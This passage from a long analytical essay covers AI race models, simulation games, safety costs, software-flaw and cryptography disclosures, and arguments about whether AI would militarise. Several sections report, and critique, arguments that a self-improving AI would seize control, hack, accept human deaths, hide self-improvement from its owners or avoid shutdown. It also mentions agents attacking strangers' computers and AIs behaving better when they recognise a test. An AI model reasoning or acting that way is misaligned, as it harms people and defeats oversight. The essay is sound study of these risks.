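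AI companies today know far more about one another than researchers did in 2013. They can try a rival's product as soon as it goes on sale, and outside groups compare the results. They know less about the models their rivals use only internally. The present race is therefore closest to the case where everyone's capability is public. The leading companies are also close in capability, which is the most dangerous position.

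### Luck and the option to wait

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their model has a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how reliably the higher score wins. In a race between two teams, a decisiveness of 0 gives each an even chance, whatever their scores. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 88 per cent if it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, luck disappears and the model gives the same safety levels as *Racing to the Precipice*.

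Luck can reverse the conclusion about information, making public information safer than private information. If luck matters a great deal, two teams that know they are close have little reason to cut corners, because doing so hardly improves their chances. A team that knows it is far behind may also give up. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is safer than private information if decisiveness (which is lower when luck matters more) is below 6, and more dangerous if it is above 6.

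They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they worked in secret, spent heavily and took more risks. The case fits the model, but the scientists' earlier openness doesn't show that they were careful, and the war had also given the Americans a strong reason to hurry.

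Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could increase risk by making progress look more certain than it was, since many experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster than they expected, and AI companies now spend billions on computing power because they are confident it will produce better models. By this standard, the race has become more decisive, and the more pessimistic results of the 2013 model apply better than they did in 2023.

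Both models also begin by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's AI add to the danger, both states take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care if the other's carelessness could still cause a disaster. This version seems more realistic, since a company in second place can also build an AI that it can't control.

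*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) drops a different assumption, that states must use a technology as soon as they can build it. In its model, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, but risks its rival using it first. This option to wait produces two surprising results.

A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Suppose Sudland is somewhat behind, hates losing and already has a version of the technology that might work. It may gamble on that version because it doesn't expect to win by waiting. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. If Sudland is hopelessly behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it doesn't gamble, and the danger rises as it catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a smaller lead is never safer.

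Second, making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example with low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version of a weapon if each use has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 15 per cent, both states use the weapon at every stage of the race, much as drivers may go faster after the council improves a road's surface. A disaster is then more likely than before, although further improvements would eventually make the race safer.

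Higher enmity does not reduce the danger in any of these models. But they leave out deals like the one in Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing model, so their results on enmity apply only when rivals fail to reach such a deal.

### Spending more or going slower

A developer can be careful by putting more resources into safety or by taking more time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the two in a model of three companies as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety and chooses how to split the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

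Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that was best for the group, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. If they kept racing but had to increase the share of their computing power used for safety fivefold, to 25 per cent, the chance would fall only to 53.6 per cent, so slowing down reduces the risk far more.

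Companies in this model race because each hopes to win most of the market by arriving first, and because each counts only its own share of the damage its speed might cause. Gan finds that competition for the market matters more in the main example, but the size of this effect partly reflects how Gan built the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of competition to the level that would make them choose that.

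The benefit of going slower also depends on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs time but no dedicated computing power. If safety research depended mainly on computing power, a bigger budget would help more. But the assumption is reasonable for work such as watching how people use a model over several months, which extra chips can't speed up.

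Gan uses the model to criticise the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do better safety work, but they would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much from going faster.

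Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published every discovery immediately, since none of them could then get ahead by hurrying. This is consistent with the finding that information can be dangerous, because a company that learns only that a rival is close still has a reason to hurry. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing everything would also help foreign rivals.

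### Two kinds of dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses the example of two states, Norland and Sudland, deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. The first number in each cell is Norland's payoff and the second is Sudland's.

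| | Sudland refrains | Sudland builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Norland builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Sudland refrains, Norland gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If Sudland builds, Norland gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Norland builds in either case, and so does Sudland, so both end up with −1 when both could have had 0 by refraining. A promise to refrain wouldn't help, because each would do better by breaking it.

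Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Each side prefers to refrain if the other does, and competes only because it fears that the other will. These are their payoffs, rearranged so that Norland's comes first:

| | Sudland refrains | Sudland builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland refrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Norland builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

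If Sudland refrains, Norland gets 10 by refraining and only 2 by building. If Sudland builds, Norland gets 1 by building and nothing by refraining. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, Norland should refrain if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that Sudland will too. The two states would need some way to check on each other, but it could be far from perfect.

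Katzke and Futerman reach these payoffs by accepting the belief of racing's supporters that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving its builders little time to learn to control it. Even if the builders controlled it, a few people would command something stronger than their country's army, which could end that country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state should not want to build superintelligence even if its rival holds back.

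*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows which beliefs make the race a prisoner's dilemma and which make it a trust dilemma. Suppose a state values winning safely at 1, losing control of its AI at −9, and mutual restraint at 0. If the chance of losing control is p, building alone is worth (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. When p is below 10 per cent, this is positive, so the state builds and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is above 10 per cent, the state prefers to refrain as long as its rival does, and the race is a trust dilemma. The threshold falls to 1 per cent if the state values losing control at −99, and rises to 50 per cent if it values it at −1.

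How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and each state has an even chance of winning if both build. When p is 11 per cent, a state should refrain only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will refrain too. When p is 20 per cent, 44 per cent is enough. If losing were four times as bad, the state would need to be 67 per cent sure at that same p. A race can therefore be a trust dilemma in theory and still be very hard to stop.

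Leaders also have to believe in the danger for it to deter them. Trump has dismissed it, and a president who thinks the chance of disaster is near zero faces a prisoner's dilemma whatever the true risk is. One such leader is enough to start a race, because a rival who expects him to build will build too. Not every leader shares his citizens' interests, either. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a harm to the winning state, but the person who would hold that power might want it.

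### How people behave in simulated races

Experiments with volunteers can show whether people respond to competition as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a two-player race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

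Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum risk was 90 per cent than if it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe moves either. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to move unsafely if their opponent had just done so, with the odds about 80 per cent higher in one version of the analysis.

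People who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the frustrated laggard does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. That result is less certain, because it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would harm the rival too. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that they would risk a catastrophe.

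Longer games include more of the politics. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its AI research among projects and takes up to two other actions, such as recruiting scientists or signing a treaty. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens. If a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe, with odds that depend on the team's earlier safety work.

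When all research in the game was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority. Some teams signed agreements to slow down and then secretly broke them. For example, the players running Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was complete, then advanced it anyway. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from using its AI. The best outcomes almost always required cooperation, preferably with years of building trust before the final turns.

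These results are suggestive, but the design of the game produced some of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped invent the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Such players know the subject well, but they may act out the race they have read about.

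The games do show one way in which safety can decline without anyone choosing to be reckless. Players had limited research to assign each turn. Projects that made their AI more capable also helped them recruit scientists and do more research later, but safety work did not. A real company that puts off safety research for a month may have equally ordinary reasons.

### What safety costs developers

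Whether a careful programme can compete depends on the extra resources its safety work requires, which researchers often call the alignment tax. Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of an AI. Gan's figure of 5 per cent of computing power is also an assumption, and neither figure comes from a company's accounts.

Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how long a larger safety budget would delay a company. Suppose the company doubled the share of its computing power that goes to safety, from 5 to 10 per cent, by taking it from capability research. Work that would have taken 18 months would take about 18 days longer, and the company would learn about safety roughly a fifth faster. The delay is short because doubling research computing power makes research only about 40 per cent faster, so losing a little of it slows research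 only slightly. A company two months ahead would keep most of its lead.

Waiting sets a developer back more. Anthropic's six-week postponement would have used up half of a three-month lead if its research had also stopped. Anthropic has also moved staff to safety work, which leaves fewer people for other work. A leading company chose to do both while competing, so competition does not prevent all safety work. These examples don't show how much more it would have done without rivals.

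Some safety work, such as training models on human ratings, also improves the product, so companies would do it even if they cared only about profit. An army likewise has reason to want targeting software that follows its orders. Under competition, developers are more likely to skip safety work that customers and generals never notice, such as checking whether a model would behave differently if it were much more powerful.

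This is why people can disagree so widely about how much time safety takes. Those who say a few extra weeks are enough may be right about the precautions that today's products need. Amodei's extra year or two and MIRI's decades are estimates for much more powerful AI.

### What would settle the question

Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. For each new model, they could report how much computing power and staff time went into safety, and how many days the work delayed its release. They could also train two small versions of the same model, one with all their usual safety measures and one without, and compare their capabilities and how long each took. Independent auditors would need to confirm the figures, since companies have reason to exaggerate both how much safety work holds them back, to avoid regulation, and how much of it they do, to look responsible.

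Release dates would test the effect of competition more directly. If companies regularly shortened their safety tests in the weeks after a rival released a better model, competition would be lowering safety. If companies with longer leads also tested for longer, that would support the theoretical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The comparison would have to allow for the size of each AI model, because more powerful models need more testing anyway.

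Enmity is harder to measure, but researchers could ask officials to choose between a rival's certain safe win and a gamble that brings either a safe win for their own country or a disaster. An official who finds the two equally attractive when the gamble has a 50 per cent chance of success has an enmity of 0.5. One who finds them equally attractive at 10 per cent has an enmity of 0.9. Officials might not answer honestly, and they might choose differently in a crisis.

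Even rough answers would be useful. With a seven-month lead, the United States could spend seven months on precautions if China's enmity were 1, and 14 months if it were 0.5. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the lower enmity could allow a careful American programme to win. If the precautions take decades, no plausible lead would be long enough.

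## Whether defensive AI research can stay defensive

Research can make an AI safe for its builders without stopping them from using it to attack others. Advocates of Friendly AI expected the AI to prevent this by choosing protective work and refusing to design weapons. Critics answer that any AI with rivals would have to arm itself, however kind its goals. Governments also want weapons and can put heavy pressure on a supplier that refuses.

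### An AI that refuses to design weapons

In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that a Friendly AI doing research would tend to advance a technology's defensive and economic uses ahead of its offensive ones. In his example of nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, the AI would work enthusiastically on "Immunity systems" to protect people from dangerous nanomachines and would flatly refuse to develop nanotechnological weapons.

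Such an AI could help without any ban, just by changing the order in which inventions arrive. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to make a vaccine against every strain of influenza, and ten years to engineer a deadly new strain. If the AI helps only with the vaccine and finishes it in two years, people have eight years to get vaccinated before the new strain exists.

Refusing to make weapons is less reliable, because customers can go elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagined an AI of roughly human ability telling a customer with a harmful request to buy a "tool-level AI" instead, meaning software with no representation of its own purpose. The customer probably would, so the refusal would protect people only if the tool did the job much worse. But a less scrupulous company's model, a few months behind the best, might do it almost as well.

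The AI would also have to tell defence from attack. Suppose Norland asks its AI for a shield that destroys incoming missiles. The shield kills nobody, but it would let Norland attack Sudland without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972, partly for this reason. An AI that is Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense would consider people in Sudland and might insist on protecting both countries. One that meets McGinnis's looser definition, which leaves room for AI weapons, could build the shield for Norland alone.

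### The argument that rivals would force it to arm

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), argue that a self-improving AI with large ambitions would acquire a drive to militarise, even if it only wanted to help people. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. **The AI's goal covers the whole world.** An AI that wants to protect everyone has to be able to reach everyone.
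2. **Others stand in its way.** Its owners could switch it off, governments could attack it, and other teams could build AIs with different goals.
3. **It needs a way to overcome them.** It can't count on persuading them all, so it acquires the means to force them.
4. **An AI that holds back loses.** If it declines to take over the world, another AI may do so soon afterwards.

They define militarisation broadly, as making instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, and adopting strategies meant to win. This includes hacking, and it would include disabling every nuclear missile on Earth without hurting anyone, since the missiles' owners would see that as an act of war. The definition fits what Norland did to Sudland's launchers. But it also means that an AI could "militarise" and never kill anybody, so the conclusion is milder than it sounds unless the AI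 also has reason to use violence.

Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI in a hurry would have a reason to harm people. Before it became superintelligent, it would have little time to plan, and brutal plans can take less computation than elegant ones. It might provoke a nuclear war to stop rivals from developing. A benevolent AI would prefer to spare people, but if its success were in doubt, it might decide that some deaths were worth the good it could do later. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this reasoning to that of communism's supporters, who accepted millions of victims for the sake of a happy society that never came.

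Even two benevolent AIs might arm against each other. They could exchange their source code to prove that their goals matched, but either could send fake code, so each would have to prepare for deception. Caring about people would also make them easier to blackmail, because one could threaten to hurt people unless the other shut down. After winning, an AI might never disarm, since it could always imagine another enemy, such as a disobedient copy of itself or a civilisation in space.

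The fourth step is the weakest. If several AIs fight for control of the world, an unarmed one will probably lose, but that doesn't mean they have to fight. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI with no wish to dominate would have too little effect on events to matter. This seems wrong, because an AI that ended malaria and then went on to the next disease would change the world a great deal without ruling it.

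### How speed and the number of rivals change the danger

The kind of weapons an AI would need depends on how quickly it improves and how close its rivals are. Turchin and Denkenberger's reasoning gives three main cases:

| Situation | How the AI would probably fight | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fast improvement, rivals far behind | Hacking and other subtle methods | One AI gains permanent control |
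| Fast improvement, rivals close behind | Whatever is ready | Teams rush to start AIs they haven't finished |
| Slow improvement, several rivals | Large arsenals of destructive weapons | A cold war that turns hot by accident |

The gap between the first AI and the second depends partly on how many teams are competing. If 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first, on average. With five teams, the average gap would be about two months. The leader would pull further ahead if each improvement made the next one easier, but the others would catch up if improvements got harder.

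A single dominant AI would not necessarily bring peace either. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) considers an AI that makes the highest decisions for a whole society. It might end war, or it might start a catastrophic one between the people who have such an AI and those still trying to build theirs. Those still building would have good reason to attack early, as advocates of deterrence by sabotage recognise.

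Turchin and Denkenberger also expect military projects to get ahead of civilian ones. An AI whose owners want it to gain power can improve itself openly, and they will restart it if it crashes, whereas an AI that wants to escape its owners has to hide its self-improvement from them. Once governments saw the military advantage, they might seize civilian research, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. Making AI obey its owners would not prevent any of this, as Norland's AI shows.

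They offer four peaceful alternatives:

- Governments could ban advanced AI everywhere.
- An international project could build an AI Nanny like Goertzel's.
- Developers could create thousands or millions of AIs, so that none had an advantage over the others.
- Developers could build AIs that never change their goals or form new subgoals, such as acquiring weapons.

Only the ban and the nanny would remove the rivals. Creating many AIs is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, in which close rivals are the reason for arming. It could work if the AIs were so evenly matched that none could ever gain by attacking, but they would have to stay that way after every new invention. An AI that cannot form new subgoals resembles Yudkowsky's researcher who turns down weapons work, and Turchin and Denkenberger admit that its competitors could gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction.

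### Is power useful for almost any goal?

The militarisation argument builds on Shulman and Armstrong's point that resources and protection help with almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. The online essay *Instrumental Convergence*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

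However, drivers who need fuel almost always buy it rather than take it by force. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about money in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI will disempower humanity, one has to show that it would pursue power almost regardless of the harm to everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states also seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people abroad.

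Some researchers have tried to prove the premise mathematically. In the best-known theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues shuffle an agent's rewards among all the situations it could end up in. They show that at least as many shufflings favour keeping more situations within reach as favour keeping fewer. An agent that shuts down stays in one situation for ever, so most agents would tend to avoid shutting down.

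Thorstad responds by supposing that engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, which the AI can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains more situations than the outside world, so by the theorem's reasoning most AIs would tend to go there. If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy way to keep AIs harmless. If it is absurd, because the situations in Dreamland are much alike, then counting situations is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

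Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about training from random shuffling. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of bad alternatives doesn't make it lucky that she got across safely. As evidence that AI can learn such values, he reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident attacked strangers' computers even though models of that generation could easily have explained why this was wrong.

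Other philosophers accept a weaker version of the premise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow shows that even agents with randomly selected desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and that preserve their desires. Neither tendency amounts to a desire for conquest, and the first could discourage war because the results of war are hard to predict.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with unknown goals do tend to prefer more of it, in several precise senses. But often nobody can say which of two options gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an AI must choose between a shield and a lever:

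| | Shield | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Rules out any one outcome | Makes any one outcome more likely |
| Chance of the outcome the AI picks | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of each other outcome | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |

An AI whose only goal is to avoid one disaster will take the shield, because the lever would leave a one-in-six chance of that disaster. An AI whose goal is to bring about one particular outcome will take the lever, which gives it a one-in-two chance of success, compared with one in three with the shield. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the AI's goals. This is encouraging for defensive research, since an AI that mainly aims to prevent catastrophes could have good reason to prefer protection to influence.

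Tarsney argues that the premise predicts most when an AI has a good chance of nearly absolute power, which almost any agent would find tempting, but that it predicts little in a world with many strong powers, where seeking more is risky and takes a lot of resources. That undermines Turchin and Denkenberger's general claim but not their point about rivals. A country that doesn't want power still buys tanks if its neighbour does. It may not need them if it can protect itself in some other way, so whether it has to arm depends largely on whether defence works.

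### Favouring protective technologies

The offence-defence balance is whether a technology makes attack or protection easier and cheaper. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed changing this balance by controlling which technologies arrive first. It recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. This policy requires more of governments than Yudkowsky's selective support, which only speeds technologies up. Bostrom admitted that protective technologies can also do harm, since surveillance that catches terrorists can also help dictators.

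Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It adds the political condition that tools favouring defence should not give more power to a central authority (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). A camera in every home might prevent attacks, but it would put everyone at the mercy of whoever watched the footage. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge.

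His biological example is a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and software updates let pocket testers detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then avoid infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out.

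Air filters are almost purely defensive, since they can't be used to spread an infection. Research on viruses is much harder to keep defensive. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. AI that speeds up biology could help with both kinds of work, so d/acc would direct money and researchers towards air filters first.

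In cybersecurity, defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to help them do so in 2026 by limiting access to its flaw-finding model, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders. The Next Web reports that about 50 organisations had access. One flaw the model found was in wolfSSL, a security library used in cars, household devices and industrial machines. An attacker could have used it to forge a digital certificate and pose as a legitimate service. The AI's work is purely defensive if the library's developers fix the flaw and users install the update before an attacker finds it.

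Buterin takes seriously the objection that defensive work is too slow. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be no time to filter the world's air or repair its software, and people would also have to slow dangerous AI. He would first make those who use, sell or build AI liable for the harm it does. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. His optimism about defence therefore depends partly on being able to delay dangerous AI.

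### What software flaws show

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in the first ten and a half months of 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

Because the total number of flaws is growing, a steady share still works out at about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 the year before. The steady share suggests that attackers have not suddenly begun to exploit most of what AI finds. It mostly leaves out flaws that attackers discover and keep secret, because those don't appear in public records until somebody notices an attack. Some flaws recorded in October may also lead to attacks next year.

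Anthropic's own programme provides more detailed evidence on whether finding software flaws leads to fixing them. A post on the mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026) quotes the company's public count from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
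| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between those dates. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. If others match Mythos within eighteen months, as Anthropic expected, attackers could have similar tools long before the repairs are complete.

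The backlog probably overstates the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, and some may be mistaken. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about one in six of Anthropic's nearly 38,000 candidates. Maintainers may also repair the worst flaws first. But a patch protects only people who install it, and many owners of cars and factory machines will be slow to do so.

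VulnCheck's count is less favourable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, which puts the share fixed at 4 per cent. The public ledger seems to lag behind Anthropic's headline figures, since VulnCheck found 202 fixes in it during an earlier review, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

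Neither count measures how many repairs the programme caused. VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch came out before Anthropic reported the flaw. For one flaw in OpenSSL, another widely used security library, the company AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If two defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker can find it too.

Human work is the bottleneck in fixing the flaws that AI finds. In May Anthropic said that independent review by people was the slowest part of its process, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, must then write and test a repair. Companies with large staffs do better. Anthropic reports that its partner Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in a release, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The same AI can therefore strengthen a large company's defences while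 leaving a small project with a list of weaknesses it has no time to repair.

### What the cryptographic weaknesses show

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found them while testing unreleased models. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies told the US government first and have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

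A weakness of this kind is hard to fix with an ordinary patch because the fault is in the mathematics, not in one company's code. Users have to move to a different algorithm. Both companies plan to finish moving to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, but banks, ministries and makers of small devices may take years. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching won't protect messages that a spy has already copied.

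The discovery is strong evidence that a developer can end up with something like a weapon without an army asking for one. It also shows that competing laboratories can agree to keep such a discovery secret and warn the authorities, as a defensive programme should. It is not yet clear that the secret will last, because two companies got this far independently and others may be close behind.

Outsiders still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. The secrecy protects people from attackers, but it also keeps many defenders from helping, because until the companies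 say more, only a small circle can work out what resources an attack would take or which systems to replace first.

### When the government wants the technology

Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, because they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. He expects safety laws to exempt them and companies that work closely with them. If he is right about the exemptions, a developer's own conditions of use may be the main limit on what armed forces do with its AI.

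Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts to permit any lawful use. When Anthropic kept its two exceptions, he threatened to cut the company off or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry.

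On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

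Anthropic accepted most military work, and its model was part of the targeting software that the Pentagon used in the war with Iran, so the dispute was not about keeping Claude defensive. The company objected to only two uses, which concerned who makes the decision to kill and whom the government watches. The episode is nevertheless a useful test of refusal, because those two objections put all of the company's federal business at risk even though its product was valuable. A company that refused all offensive work could expect at least as much pressure.

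It also confirms part of Yudkowsky's view and part of Turchin and Denkenberger's. A supplier can refuse, but the customer can go to another the same day. The government also threatened to use wartime powers over civilian AI, although it did not seize anything, and a court was willing to block the government. In a country where courts could not do that, a company's refusal would probably mean much less.

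The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the cryptographic discoveries and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

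The NSA protects the US government's communications and also breaks into those of other countries. A pause would help it protect US communications by keeping new weaknesses from criminals and foreign spies, and would help it break into foreign ones if it learned of weaknesses that its targets could not repair. The request alone doesn't show which purpose mattered more. On 2 December the agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. A defender would do this, but so would an agency that hoped to exploit the weaknesses abroad, because it would want to protect its own side first.

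The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She favours careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This seems right if rivals are only months behind, since a pause would delay the repairs more than the attacks. If the American companies were several years ahead, a short pause would do less harm, because users could move to safer algorithms before anyone else found the weaknesses.

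### Evidence that could decide it

For software, researchers could measure how long it takes after a flaw is discovered for a patch to reach most users' machines, and how long it takes attackers to exploit the flaw. Suppose patches reach most machines after 90 days and attacks begin after 120, which leaves defenders a margin of 30 days. If AI cuts the patching time to 60 days but attacks begin after 20, defenders are worse off even though they patch faster. Researchers who only counted the flaws found or fixed would miss this.

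For cryptography, the companies could publish what they found once most important systems had switched, along with the dates when they made each discovery and told the government. A long delay before officials warned American allies or the makers of ordinary software would suggest that the government had kept the weaknesses for its own use. Governments could also publish what uses their AI contracts permit. If companies regularly turned down offensive work and kept their other contracts, refusal would look like a much stronger safeguard than it did in February.

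Researchers could test the militarisation argument on AI agents in simulated worlds. They could give the agents a benevolent goal and a budget for medicine, shields and weapons, then vary the number of rivals, how far behind they are and how well shields work. If the agents bought weapons even when shields were reliable, that would be evidence for the general drive to militarise that Turchin and Denkenberger propose. If they armed only when shields failed and a rival was close behind, better defences would be the remedy. The agents would have to believe the world was real, since an AI that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

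## Whether rivals can check what the others are building

A state that can't see what its rival is building has to prepare for the worst, even if neither wants to race. Joint laboratories, treaties and threats of sabotage therefore all depend on verification that can detect a secret project before it succeeds.

The first writers to consider verification thought it close to hopeless. McGinnis, thinking of researchers working in garages, called it a "nonstarter" in 2010 and doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. Shulman and Armstrong wrote a year later that inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout every member country, which they called "incredibly intrusive monitoring". They also thought late discovery would be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons, because other countries can still punish a state that has secretly built a bomb,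 but one that has secretly had an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish.

### What outsiders can see

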